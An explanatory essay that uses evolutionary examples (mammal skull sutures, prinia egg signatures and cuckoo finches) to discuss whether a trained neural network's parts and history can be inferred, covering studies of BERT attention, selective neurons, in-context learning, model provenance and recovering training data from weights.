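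Here too, the adaptationist can reply that sutures may be an adaptation for growth, since skull bones grow at the sutures, allowing the skull to expand with the brain. Selection for easier births could also have changed how wide sutures are in mammals, or how long they stay open. Darwin's comparison refutes only the claim that sutures first arose for birth.

### Why useless similarities say more about ancestry

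Darwin's argument about sutures requires evidence that mammals, birds and reptiles share ancestors. He noted that useful similarities, such as the fins of whales and fish, are poor evidence of shared ancestry, while useless ones can be very good evidence. Humans and monkeys both have tailbones, for example, although humans have no tail.

The probabilities in this table are invented, but they show how large the difference can be.

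| What two species share | Probability if they have a common ancestor | Probability if they do not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A useful trait | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| A useless trait | 0.9 | 0.01 | 90 |

With these numbers, about 38 independent useful traits would provide as much evidence as one useless trait. The strength of the evidence depends on how improbable the trait would be without a common ancestor, not on uselessness itself. The human tailbone, for example, has a function as an attachment point for muscles, but that doesn't explain why it looks like the base of a tail.

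Some useful traits are also excellent evidence of common ancestry. Darwin pointed out that a human hand, a bat's wing, a porpoise's fin and a horse's leg share the same framework of bones. Nearly all living things also use the same genetic code, the rules by which cells turn genes into proteins, even though a different code could have met the same need.

Sober and Steel (2015), in *Similarities as Evidence for Common Ancestry*, explain such cases with a model in which a trait can take several forms. If two species share one of these forms, the likelihood ratio in favour of common ancestry is:

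> 1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*) × e^(−2*rt*)

Here *p* is the long-run probability that a species has this form, *r* is the rate at which the trait changes, and *t* is the time since the two species would have separated. The ratio is high if the form is improbable and the trait changes slowly. If *p* is 0.01 and e^(−2*rt*) is 0.5, the ratio is 50.5. If the trait changed twice as fast, e^(−2*rt*) would be 0.25 and the ratio would fall to about 26.

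*Stabilising selection*, which removes departures from the existing form, slows change, so it can make a useful trait better evidence of ancestry than a trait that drifts by chance. Selection that pushes species towards one form has the opposite effect, because it makes that form probable whatever their ancestry. *Similarities as Evidence for Common Ancestry* concludes that Darwin overgeneralised, and suggests that stabilising selection may explain both the framework of bones and the genetic code. The philosopher Tim Lewens agrees that selection need not hide ancestry. In *Backwards in Retrospect*, he describes circumstances in which biologists could infer common ancestry even if selection were the only important force in evolution.

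Once biologists have a family tree, they can use it to investigate how useful traits arose, as Darwin did with the sutures. Sober points out that working out why selection favoured a trait often requires knowing what the ancestors were like, whereas evidence of common ancestry doesn't require any trait to have evolved by selection.

### The prinia's eggs

The eggs of the tawny-flanked prinia, a small African warbler, differ greatly in colour and markings between females, though each female's own eggs look much alike. In *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, which uses the case as a lesson for AI research, Saphra writes that European scientists first took the markings for camouflage. The naturalist Charles Swynnerton suggested instead that they work like signatures. The cuckoo finch lays eggs that mimic the prinia's in prinia nests, and its chick usually outcompetes all of the host's young. A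 prinia that recognises her own eggs can throw out the foreign one.

The speckles on a single egg could be camouflage or a signature. Comparing eggs from many nests supports the signature explanation, because camouflage alone doesn't obviously explain why neighbours' eggs differ so much. But researchers had to do an experiment to find out whether the birds use these differences.

Spottiswoode and Stevens (2011), in *How to evade a coevolving brood parasite*, tested prinias and two related warblers in Zambia by replacing one egg in a nest with an egg from another female of the same species and checking three days later whether it was still there. Differences in colour and pattern predicted which eggs the birds rejected. Prinias had the most varied eggs of the three species but were the worst at noticing small differences, while red-faced cisticolas had the least varied eggs and were the best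 at noticing them. In a simulation, having varied eggs and noticing small differences worked about equally well as defences.

The experiment shows what the markings do now, but not that they evolved for this purpose. Prinias could be using variation that arose for another reason, as the heron uses its wings for shade. If parasites caused the variation, species with parasites should have more distinctive eggs than related species without parasites.

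In *Hosts of avian brood parasites have evolved egg signatures* (2015), Caves, Stevens and colleagues tested this prediction on 22 species of warblers and weavers from one part of Zambia, 12 of them parasitised. They measured nine features of colour, brightness and pattern. The eggs of parasitised species carried more information about which female had laid them, mainly because their features were less closely linked. For example, if eggs are blue or white and have large or small spots, there are four kinds of egg when colour and spot size vary independently, but only two when all blue eggs have large spots and all white eggs have small ones. With four kinds, a parasite is less likely to match the nest it lays in. The researchers also found that the species' family relationships alone could not explain the difference.

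When we compare species, some other difference between them may have affected both their eggs and their parasites. Populations that have escaped from parasites provide a better test. People took village weavers from Africa to the islands of Hispaniola and Mauritius, which had none of the diederik cuckoos that mimic the weavers' eggs in Africa. Lahti (2005), in *Evolution of bird eggs in the absence of cuckoo parasitism*, compared the island birds with African ones. On both islands, eggs had come to vary less between females and more within a clutch, so the signatures were breaking down. Chance could have changed the eggs of one small founding population, but it is less likely to have produced the same changes in two.

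Even so, parasites are not the only influence on egg colour. Lahti (2008) found in *Population Differentiation and Rapid Evolution of Egg Color* that the island eggs had also become a more intense blue-green, which may protect them from strong sunlight. Results from another bird, the leiothrix, are mixed. *Egg color variation, but not egg rejection behavior, changes* reports that in Hawaii, where the leiothrix faces no cuckoos, the background colour of its eggs varies less between nests than in its native range. One measure of the colour of the markings showed the opposite pattern, perhaps because leiothrix recognise their eggs by the background.

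Island weavers reject foreign eggs less often than African weavers do because the eggs have become harder to tell apart. *Persistence of Egg Recognition in the Absence of Cuckoo Brood Parasitism* (Lahti, 2006) found no significant difference in the birds' ability to recognise foreign eggs after allowing for the changes in the eggs. An observer who saw only the lower rejection rate could easily conclude, wrongly, that the island birds had lost this ability.

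Females of some species lay in the nests of their own kind. *Host responses to interspecific brood parasitism* argues that egg rejection may have evolved as a defence against them, and that its effect on cuckoos is a by-product. The weavers' continued ability to recognise eggs fits either this explanation or a defence against the cuckoos their ancestors faced in Africa. The breakdown of their signatures is better evidence for the cuckoo explanation, because weavers could still have laid in each other's nests on the islands.

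### What would settle the question

The islands show that cuckoos help to maintain egg signatures, but they may not be why the signatures first arose. To find that out, biologists need to know whether the signatures or the cuckoos came first. *Coevolution in Action* describes a case where the order is clearer. Two species of parrotbill, a group of small Asian birds, are cuckoo hosts and lay white eggs as well as blue ones. Six closely related species lay only blue eggs. One of the two hosts also lives on Taiwan, where there are no cuckoos, and researchers have found only blue eggs there. The simplest explanation is that the ancestors laid blue eggs, and that white ones appeared after cuckoos began to parasitise them.

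Even when the order is known, there may be several explanations, and a good test is one for which they predict different results. Female cuckoo finches, for example, look like harmless weavers of the genus *Euplectes*. *Evidence for aggressive mimicry in an adult brood parasitic bird* gives three possible reasons. If the likeness comes from shared ancestry, cuckoo finches should look more like their closest relatives, the *Vidua* finches, than like weavers. If it comes from living in the same grassland, all three groups should look alike. If cuckoo finches evolved to fool their hosts, they should look more like weavers than like *Vidua* finches. Distinguishing these explanations therefore requires comparing cuckoo finches with *Vidua* finches as well as with weavers.

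Sometimes biologists can also watch the process continue. *Chase-away evolution maintains imperfect mimicry in a brood parasite–host system* uses prinia and cuckoo finch eggs from 1970 to 2020. The parasitic cuckoo finches' eggs evolved rapidly but remained imperfect mimics because the prinias' eggs were changing too.

Together, the experiments, the comparisons between species and the island populations are strong evidence that parasites shaped the signatures on prinia eggs, but they don't show why the ancestors of prinias first laid speckled eggs. The cuckoo finch's line separated from its closest living relatives about 20 million years ago. If a family tree of the warblers showed that speckles were older than that, cuckoo finches could not have caused the first ones, and camouflage might explain them after all.

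## Does a trained neural network show which parts mattered in its training?

Someone who saves enough checkpoints while training a neural network can look up when one of its parts appeared and what the network could do at the time. Biologists can only estimate whether speckled eggs are older than cuckoo finches, because they don't have the ancestors to examine.

Most researchers in *interpretability*, the field that tries to explain what happens inside neural networks, study only finished networks. In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), the computer scientist Naomi Saphra argues that this makes it hard to tell a useful analysis from a pleasing story. A part of a finished network may be a vestige like the human tailbone, something a later ability needed in order to develop, or a side effect of training that never did anything.

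Researchers usually test a part of a network by removing it, which normally means setting its activations to zero, and measuring how much worse the network performs. *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* explains how this test can mislead. The network may have needed a part to reach its final state even if removing that part now does no harm, just as some animals may have needed webbing for gliding before they could evolve wings. Removing a useless part can also do harm if other parts have adjusted to cancel out the noise it makes.

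Saphra had to guard against such a mistake in her own work. She and her colleagues had fine-tuned text classifiers (that is, further trained existing networks on a narrower task) using different random seeds. The finished classifiers fell into clusters, and some clusters coped better with unfamiliar examples. The researchers suspected that training had trapped the classifiers in different places. But the worse cluster might have contained slower runs that would have reached the better one with more training, and the finished classifiers were consistent with either explanation. Checkpoints showed that classifiers near the centre of a cluster became more firmly attached to it as training continued, although some others moved to a better one.

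Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue more broadly that researchers should study training to learn why a network developed a behaviour, as well as asking why it gave a particular answer. They would judge progress by whether researchers can predict a network's properties before training ends, correct its development during training, and eventually design training that reliably produces the properties they want. Researchers can already predict a network's overall error quite well from its size and the amount of computing used to train it, but they can rarely predict which internal parts will form.

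Saphra co-wrote both that paper and the grammar study described below. Matthew Leavitt co-wrote the grammar study and also worked on the study of selective neurons. The main evidence for this position therefore comes from overlapping groups of researchers.

### Looking for stages

In 2023, Jesse Hoogland and colleagues proposed *developmental interpretability*, a research programme focused on the stages of training. They expect networks to form much of their internal structure in distinct stages, so they look for the boundaries between stages and then try to work out what formed in each.

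A network's error can fall smoothly while its internal workings change a great deal, so researchers also track the *local learning coefficient*. Roughly, it measures how precisely the weights must be set to keep the error low. If many weights could shift without raising the error, the coefficient is low. Hoogland and colleagues found that a small language model learned in stages, starting with which words tend to follow which, then longer phrases, and later how to copy patterns from earlier in a text.

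Biderman and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Kangaslahti and colleagues found sudden gains in particular skills. The gains became visible only when the researchers separated the examples by type, which supports looking beyond the average error. But a boundary between stages shows only that something changed. Researchers have to interfere with a new part to learn whether it caused a new ability.

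### Attention that follows grammar

The most thorough example concerns BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT is a *transformer*, the kind of network behind today's large language models. Transformers contain *attention heads*, which determine how much information each word takes from each of the others. BERT learns by filling in hidden words.

In 2019, researchers noticed that some of BERT's attention heads link grammatically related words. In "The child found a red ball", one head might link "found" to its object, "ball", while another links "red" to "ball". This pattern became known as *syntactic attention structure*. Another team found that removing specialised heads of this kind from a finished transformer hurt its performance more than removing other heads. It therefore seemed likely that the network used them to handle grammar.

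Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) tested this conclusion in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*. They measured how often the best head for each grammatical relation linked the right pair of words. They also measured grammatical ability with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". A network gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so random guessing would score 50 per cent.

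The researchers first compared 25 finished BERT models that differed only in their random seeds. Models with more of the structure were not clearly better at grammar or at filling in hidden words. This is only weak evidence against the structure's importance, because all 25 models may have had as much of it as they needed.

Chen and colleagues then trained three new models and examined their checkpoints. In each, the structure appeared abruptly about 20,000 steps into training, while the error fell steeply. Grammatical ability jumped soon afterwards, just as the structure levelled off. They dated each jump to the checkpoint where the score's rate of improvement increased most. If a score was 30 at one checkpoint, 32 at the next and 60 at the one after, they would date the jump to the middle checkpoint, where the rate rose from 2 points to 28. Five of the 25 older models also had checkpoints.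 These showed the same early rise but were too far apart to show which jump came first.

The order suggests that the structure helped to produce the ability, but something else could have produced both. So the researchers changed the training. Instead of the error alone, they gave the training program this quantity to reduce:

> error in filling in hidden words + λ × total attention between grammatically linked words

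A positive λ penalizes the network for linking these words, which suppresses the structure, while a negative λ rewards the linking and promotes it. The table shows results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three runs. The third column averages results on several other language tasks after fine-tuning.

| Training | Error on hidden words | Other language tasks | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.77 | 74% | 74% |
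| Structure promoted throughout | 2.39 | 59% | 74% |
| Structure suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 69% | 67% |
| Structure suppressed for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 74% | 75% |

When the researchers promoted the structure, both it and grammatical ability appeared earlier, and when they suppressed it, neither showed its usual jump. This is much better evidence that the structure matters than the comparison of finished models or the order of events.

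Normally trained models scored 24 points above guessing on the grammar test, and models without the structure scored 17 points above. The structure helped, but the network could learn most of what the test measures without it. These results support a weaker claim than Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the structure is necessary for complex grammar.

The penalty may also have affected more than grammar. Grammatically linked words are often close together or commonly paired, as in "football match", so a network might link them for reasons other than grammar. Chen and colleagues accept that the real cause could be something closely associated with the structure they measured.

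Preventing the structure for a short time slightly improved the network's ability to fill in hidden words (last row of the table), though this advantage faded with longer training. While the penalty suppressed the structure, the network began to learn an alternative strategy at about 6,000 steps. The structure still formed if the researchers lifted the penalty well before then, sometimes more strongly than usual, but it never made its usual jump if they waited until well afterwards. Lifting the penalty while the alternative strategy was taking hold produced the worst models. The researchers could not have inferred any of this from a normally trained BERT, which never goes through that sequence.

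The models in this study are small by today's standards, and they fill in hidden words, whereas most current language models predict the next word. Biderman and colleagues still cite the study in 2026 as a good example of how to confirm what a mechanism does. They also mention a 2025 study in which Li and colleagues trained hundreds of small models and did find a relation between particular attention patterns and how the models handled unfamiliar examples. Comparing finished networks can therefore work if there are enough of them and they differ in the relevant way.

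### Neurons that respond to one kind of picture

In an image classifier, some neurons respond much more strongly to one class of picture than to the rest. Researchers measure this *class selectivity* by comparing a neuron's average response to its favourite class with its average response to the others:

> selectivity = (favourite − others) / (favourite + others)

A neuron whose activation averages 3 for goldfish and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5, while one that responds only to goldfish has a selectivity of 1.

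In the early and middle layers of a finished classifier, removing the most selective neurons does less harm than removing neurons at random. Selective neurons look important because they are easy to understand, but someone who had only the finished network could reasonably conclude that they had never mattered.

Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, examined the same kind of network throughout training. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, for 90 *epochs*, or passes through the full set of pictures. Selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch. In the early and middle layers, it then fell within a few epochs, though not to zero.

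They next added a strong penalty on selectivity in those layers. The network became much less accurate when they applied the penalty from the start of training. It did almost as well as a network with no penalty when they waited until epoch 5, after the peak had passed, and even waiting until epoch 1 avoided most of the harm.

| What the researchers did to the selective neurons | Effect |
|---|---|
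| Removed them from the finished network | Less harm than removing random neurons |
| Suppressed selectivity from the start of training | Much lower accuracy |
| Suppressed selectivity from epoch 5 onwards | Almost no effect |

The network learned badly if it never had selective neurons, but removing neurons at successive checkpoints would not have revealed this so clearly. Removing the selective ones did more harm early in training than later, though at every stage it did less harm than removing random ones.

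Ranadive and colleagues call the selective neurons in the finished network a vestige. They propose that all the layers of a new network behave similarly at first, so the whole network learns crude shortcuts from pictures to classes, and that the early layers later take on other work. They did find that the layers' representations were unusually similar at the start, but they don't know how the selective neurons help the network learn.

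The word "needed" may also be too strong. A weak penalty from the start made little difference. When the researchers applied a strong one but removed it after the first few epochs, the network recovered over 20 or more further epochs. Early selectivity therefore seems to make learning much easier, but it doesn't seem to be the only way to begin. It would also help to compare the penalty with an equally strong one on an unrelated property of the neurons, since any large disturbance in the first epoch might do harm.

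Biderman and colleagues describe these neurons as both a vestigial remnant and a side effect of training, but only a vestige must once have had a role. Suppressing the neurons early in training does damage, which is evidence that they are a vestige. Removing them from the finished network does no harm, but this fits both explanations about equally well.

### An ability that fades

Whole abilities can also disappear during training. One example is *in-context learning*, in which a network learns a new task from examples in its input, without any change to its weights. A language model does this when it sees three words in an invented code, with their meanings, and decodes a fourth.

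In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on pictures of handwritten characters. Each input had eight labelled pictures, followed by a ninth that the network had to label. Some of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so the network could copy their label. Each character also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could instead memorise the labels in its weights.

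To find out whether a network was relying on memory or learning from the examples in its context, the researchers randomly relabeled the characters, so that memory was useless and only learning from the examples could beat guessing. The networks became good at this test and then gradually lost the ability, even though their training error kept falling. An earlier study had stopped after 500,000 steps, before the ability peaked, whereas the new one ran for up to 50 million. Someone who tested only the final network might not suspect that it had once learned from context.

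The researchers thought that memorising had competed with in-context learning and won. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) revised this account, based on a study of a two-layer transformer. The network's final strategy mixed the two. It had memorised which label belonged to each character, but could use this memory only if the label appeared somewhere in the input.

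In one test, the researchers swapped the labels of two characters in the examples and then asked for the label of one of them. Suppose that character X had label 24 during training and character Y had label 25. A network that learned from the examples would answer 25 for X, and one that used the mixed strategy would answer 24. As training continued, the network switched from answering 25 to answering 24.

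The two strategies also shared parts. When the researchers put the finished second layer into earlier checkpoints, the networks behaved almost exactly as they had before, except at the very beginning of training. When they held the first layer fixed at some stage, the behaviour stopped changing. So the second layer kept working in much the same way, and changes in the first turned one strategy into the other. The slow growth of the mixed strategy also helped in-context learning appear.

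The finished network contained a clue to this past. A network with one layer can learn the mixed strategy, but this two-layer network depended heavily on both layers. Blocking one of the first layer's contributions to the second cut the network's accuracy from 98.7 to 57.5 per cent on a test where guessing scores 50. This dependence makes sense if the second layer formed partly for in-context learning, which typically uses two layers. But the researchers could recognise this only because of others' earlier work on how in-context learning operates, and they needed the checkpoints to confirm the connection.

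Both studies also found conditions in which the ability didn't fade. In the 2023 study, a penalty on large weights seemed to preserve it for as long as the researchers trained the network. In the 2025 study, it persisted when the picture to label was identical to one of the examples, rather than a different drawing of the same character.

Neither study tested a large language model, and today's large models clearly learn from context. The 2023 paper suggests that natural language delays the loss because it has many different words, most of them rarely used. Biderman and colleagues cite a milder 2025 finding by Yin and Steinhardt that language models rely less on one of the mechanisms of in-context learning to perform a task as they memorise it.

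### Attention heads that drop out

That mechanism depends on *induction heads*. When "Mrs" appears again in a text that earlier mentioned "Mrs Patel", an induction head attends to "Patel" and makes it more likely to be the next word. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues reported that these heads form abruptly early in training, at about the time that in-context learning improves. The induction heads in a finished model may be the ones that formed then.

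In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) tested up to ten published checkpoints from each of three language models, Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE, which use about a billion weights at a time. Induction heads appeared within about the first 2 per cent of training. But of all the heads in either the earliest group or the final one, only about a third were in both.

In OLMo, the difference arose because new heads joined later. In the other two models, some early heads also dropped out. When induction heads first appeared in OLMoE, the two strongest attended to the right word more than 150 times as much as to a typical other position. By the end of training, that ratio was no more than three for either head. Someone who assumed that OLMoE's final induction heads were the ones that first gave it this ability would miss the two that were strongest at the start.

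Xu then removed the heads that had lost the pattern. In Pythia, removing them early in training cut accuracy on a copying test by 10.2 percentage points, but removing them at the end made no statistically significant difference. By then they attended mainly to the first word of any text.

One of OLMoE's early heads had lost the pattern just as completely, but removing the head at the end of training still cut accuracy by 3.1 points. That is a large loss, since the complete models scored only about 4 to 5 per cent on the test by then. The head had switched to finding an earlier occurrence of the current word, which is another step in the same copying process. A researcher who saw its attention pattern disappear could have dismissed the head as a vestige, and only an experiment on the finished network showed that it still mattered.

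This study is recent, has a single author, and used only one training run of each model and a test made of random words. The heads that drop out would probably differ in another run. But the general result fits earlier research. Biderman and colleagues report that Tigges and colleagues (2024) compared checkpoints and models of different sizes, and found that the broad mechanisms stayed the same while the components that carried them out changed considerably. A finished model may therefore be a better guide to which mechanism it used earlier than to which heads performed it.

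### What a finished network can show

Experiments on finished networks are still the most direct way to find out what a part does now. Two networks with the same design and weights will respond to any input in the same way, apart from any deliberate randomness in choosing their outputs, even if one took a thousand times longer to train. So in principle, someone who wants to know only how a network works doesn't need its history. History helps in practice because finished networks are so complicated that researchers often can't tell which of several explanations is right.

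Saphra accepts much of this in her essay in The Gradient. She grants that some claims need no observation of training, such as that a neuron responds to a certain property or that a network still contains a certain kind of information. She compares these with the ancient knowledge that eyes see and hearts pump blood. She also says that claims about causes require interventions, so it isn't enough to study a series of checkpoints instead of one finished network. Many things change at once early in training, and a part that appears just before an ability may have nothing to do with it.

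Biderman and colleagues answer four other objections. One, held by some engineers, is that AI can keep improving through experiments and repairs, without a deeper theory. Biderman and colleagues reply that such repairs often fail in new conditions or at a larger scale, and nobody can predict when. Another objection is that networks are too complex and training too random for a theory. They respond that physicists and geneticists have successful statistical theories of random processes, and that researchers can already predict a network's overall error.

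A third group expects AI systems to do the research themselves, even if people can't follow it. Biderman and colleagues reply that this might produce better networks without helping anyone understand them. The last objection is that people need protection from harmful behaviour now and can't wait for a science of training. Biderman and colleagues agree that quick repairs are often necessary, and want research on training to supplement them.

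These replies are reasonable, but they support the value of studying training in general, not the claim that researchers must study it to understand a particular finished network. The experiments on grammar and selective neurons make a better case for that claim, because in both, the finished networks supported a wrong or doubtful conclusion about what had mattered in training.

### How to find out whether a part mattered

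Researchers can remove a part from a finished network, and they can also train new networks in which they prevent that part from forming. Doing both can separate possibilities that either experiment alone would leave open.

| Removing it at the end | Preventing it during training | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Harmless | A side effect, or one of several parts that can do the same job |
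| Harmless | Harmful | The network needed it while learning but no longer does |
| Harmful | Harmless | The finished network relies on it, but another part could have taken its place |
| Harmful | Harmful | It helped the network to learn, and the finished network still relies on it |

The selective neurons belong in the second row. The heads that follow grammar probably belong in the last row, but removing a useless part can also do harm if the rest of the network has adjusted to it.

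To use the table, researchers need checkpoints close enough together, especially early in training, to show when the part formed. They also need several runs with different seeds, to learn whether the part always forms and how much the results vary by chance. They have to identify the part in each run by what it does, because the head or neuron in the same position may do something else.

Finally, researchers have to interfere with the part at different times. Ranadive and colleagues would have learned much less if they had started their penalty at only one point in training. A good experiment would also disturb another part in a similar way, to check whether that has the same effect.

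Preventing a part from forming in new networks shows whether training generally needs it. Even if networks can learn without the part, it may still have mattered in one particular run. To find out, researchers could return to a checkpoint from just before the part formed and continue training twice with the same data in the same order, blocking the part in only one of the two continuations. Any large difference between the results would show what blocking the part changed in that run. Embryologists can't return an embryo to an earlier stage in this way.

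Researchers can afford to retrain a small network many times. Retraining even a billion-weight language model is expensive, which is why Xu had only one run of each. Companies rarely publish checkpoints of their largest models, so outsiders who want to know how one was trained usually have to start with the finished network.

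## How much of its training can be read from a trained neural network?

For a network with only two weights, we can calculate exactly what training erases and what it preserves.

### A network with two weights

The network multiplies each of its two inputs by a weight and adds the results, so its output is *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. Suppose it has one training example, in which the input (1, 1) should give 2. At each step, the training program calculates the error, *w*₁ + *w*₂ − 2, and adjusts each weight in proportion to that error and to its input. Both inputs are 1, so it changes both weights by the same amount. The sum of the weights moves to 2, while the difference between them stays the same.

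| Starting weights | Starting sum | Starting difference | Finished weights | Output for (1, 1) | Output for (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| (3, 0) | 3 | 3 | (2.5, −0.5) | 2 | 3 |
| (4, 1) | 5 | 3 | (2.5, −0.5) | 2 | 3 |

All three networks give the right answer for the training example, so testing them on it reveals nothing about where they started. For the new input (1, −1), the output equals the difference between the weights, which distinguishes the network that started at (0, 0) from the other two. No input can distinguish the other two from each other, because their finished weights are identical. Training takes many different starting sums of the weights to the same final sum, but it preserves the starting difference.

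The number of steps is lost too. If each step subtracts a quarter of the error from both weights, the error halves every time and soon becomes too small to matter. Even if training stops partway, the weights don't show how long it ran. A network at (4, 1) might have started there, or it might have started at (5.5, 2.5) and taken one step.

Someone who finds the weights (2.5, −0.5) can't infer a starting difference of 3 without knowing that (1, 1) was the only training example. If a second example had required (1, −1) to give 3, training would have led to (2.5, −0.5) from any starting point, and the weights would be evidence about the data instead of the start.

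Many training programs also use *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and so gradually erases the starting difference. If the weights shrink by 1 per cent per step, a difference of 3 falls to 1.1 after 100 steps and to about 0.0001 after 1,000.

### The same lessons in a different order

Larger networks can also reach the same accuracy with different weights. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained pairs of image classifiers from the same starting weights. One network in each pair learned the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned 5 to 9 first. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same images in the same order.

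In 16 of the 20 pairs, both networks were at least 97 per cent accurate and scored within 0.2 percentage points of each other, but their representations differed. Mutlu measured this difference with a score that is 0 when two networks' representations match completely in which images are similar to which. In a longer run with five pairs, the score averaged 0.15 after 10,000 shared updates and 0.19 after 50,000. The difference clearly wasn't shrinking, though five pairs are too few to show that it was growing.

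The networks also made different mistakes. After 10,000 shared updates, each got about 1.5 per cent of test images wrong, and they disagreed on about 2.7 per cent. If they had made the same mistakes, they would hardly have disagreed at all.

However, a difference between two networks doesn't tell us which of them had which history. Another of Mutlu's tests gives some evidence of this. He froze the networks and trained simple new classifiers on their representations, using 50 examples of each digit. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the classifier did better on the network that had learned 0 to 4 first. If that proportion held generally, using this test to tell which network in a pair had learned 0 to 4 first would give the right answer only three times in four. With 500 examples of each digit, the advantage almost disappeared.

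This is a small, single-author study of handwritten digits. It would help to compare pairs that learned the tasks in the same order but received the images in a different sequence, since they might also diverge. Mutlu also trained without weight decay, the force that erased the difference in the two-weight network.

Using a different type of unit in his networks seemed to reduce the difference. The usual units output nothing when their input is negative, and they receive no correction while that happens. With units that let a little of the signal through, the average score after 50,000 updates was 0.115, compared with 0.155 for the usual units under the same settings. Part of the history may therefore persist in units that have stopped learning, though this comparison also used only five pairs.

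### A record of what came last

Researchers have found that the order in which a language model learned things can be read from a single network. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, in six stages, each on facts about a different group of famous people. They replaced the people's names with invented ones such as "sjdhf", so that the model couldn't connect the names with anything it already knew. Afterwards they asked the model about the invented names and recorded its activations.

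The average activations for the six groups lay in the order of training along one direction. A simple classifier could also use the activations to distinguish names from the first stage from names from the last. It was right more than 90 per cent of the time on names it had not been trained on, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. If it misclassified first-stage and last-stage names equally often, 90 per cent accuracy would mean a likelihood ratio of 9, just above Royall's boundary for strong evidence.

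They then trained the model for 30 more epochs on all six groups mixed together. Accuracy fell to about 63 per cent, a ratio of only 1.7, so a single name became weak evidence. But the averages for the six groups were still in the right order, since many weak traces can add up to a strong one, as with the hundred lineages descended from one ancestor.

The order along this direction could reflect when the model was first trained on each group or when it was last trained on it. To find out which, the researchers added a seventh stage that trained the model again on one of the earlier groups. That group moved to the most recent end. The time of its first exposure had not changed, so the order had to depend on later exposure.

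Recency can't be the whole explanation, because the order remained after mixed training had made all six groups equally recent. The amount of training also matters, since training on one group for fifteen epochs instead of five moved it further towards the recent end. Someone who didn't know how long each stage had lasted might therefore mistake a long early stage for a later one.

The effect also appeared in other models, the largest with 8 billion weights, and differences in the model's confidence didn't fully explain it. But to train their classifier, the researchers needed names whose training stage they already knew. Like Mutlu, they used no weight decay.

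### Detecting a copied model

The same bias toward recent material can show that one model was made from another. Language models give slightly higher probabilities to texts used later in their training. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a palimpsest, a reused parchment on which the older writing still shows faintly.

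A company may suspect that a rival's chatbot runs on a modified copy of its model. To test this, the company can give the rival's model many examples from its own training data and check whether those used later in training get higher probabilities. The correlation between training order and probability is usually tiny, between about 0.001 and 0.1, but it becomes unmistakable with enough examples.

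Kuditipudi and colleagues express the result as a *p-value*, the probability of a correlation at least that strong if the two models were unrelated. They tested more than 40 models fine-tuned from Pythia and OLMo. In all but six cases, the p-value was about 1 in 100 million or smaller. In three of the models that were hardest to detect, the changes that hid the connection had also made the model much worse at predicting text.

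Developers normally shuffle their training data at random, which controls false positives. An unrelated model has no connection with that shuffle, even if it was trained on the same texts. Any correlation with the shuffled order would be due to chance, and the researchers can calculate how often that would happen.

The test also found an apparent error in a published training history. According to its documentation, one of the Pythia models was trained on a dataset with the duplicates removed, but the order of examples in the version with duplicates fitted the model far better, with a p-value of 10^−60. Researchers use this model to study how training works, so such an error could have affected their conclusions.

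The order of a model's training data can remain detectable after much more training. One OLMo model was trained on another 2.3 trillion *tokens* (words or pieces of words) after its first pass through the data. A test could still detect the order of that first pass, with a p-value below 0.0001, but it needed 256 million tokens of training text.

But the company in this example already knows the order of its own data. The test can show whether a proposed history fits a model, but it can't produce a history that nobody has proposed.

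### Working back to the data

Many companies publish a model's weights but keep its training data secret. If they also publish the model they started from, the change in the weights is a clue to the data. In the two-weight network, training from (4, 1) to (2.5, −0.5) lowered both weights by 1.5, which shows that the two inputs in the training example were equal. It doesn't show how large they were, because an example with inputs (2, 2) and target 4 would have produced the same final weights.

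Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to language models in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*. They calculate how training on each text in a large collection would move the original model's weights. They then choose a set of texts that together would move the weights towards those of the fine-tuned model.

In one test, researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 to sort news stories into four categories. They then used the fine-tuned model to label candidate passages from Wikipedia, none of which came from the real training data. A new model trained on 1,000 selected passages sorted 80 per cent of news stories correctly, compared with about 65 per cent when the passages were chosen at random and 88 per cent with the real data.

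The selected passages were useful substitutes for the real data, but they were only slightly closer to it than random ones. They shared about 85 per cent of their vocabulary with it, compared with 82 per cent for the random passages. Different data can change the weights in much the same way, so a method that starts from the weights may find texts that have a similar effect to the training data but were not part of it.

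It may be easier to recover only the proportions of different kinds of text in the training data. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) try this in *WARP*. They fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 on mixtures of known categories, then estimated each category's share from the weights before and after fine-tuning. Their best estimates were wrong by an average of 4.6 percentage points for BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2. Guessing equal shares without using the model would have been wrong by 15.4 points, so the result for GPT-2 is only a modest improvement.

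To get their best estimates, Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned many models on data mixtures they had chosen, to learn how each mixture affects the weights. This method requires examples from the same source as the secret data.

The method also worked better with artificial checkpoints, made by blending the original and finished weights, than with the real ones. The researchers had the original and finished weights in both cases, so using the real checkpoints can't have given them less information about the training. The method must make poor use of the real checkpoints.

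### How much access an investigator needs

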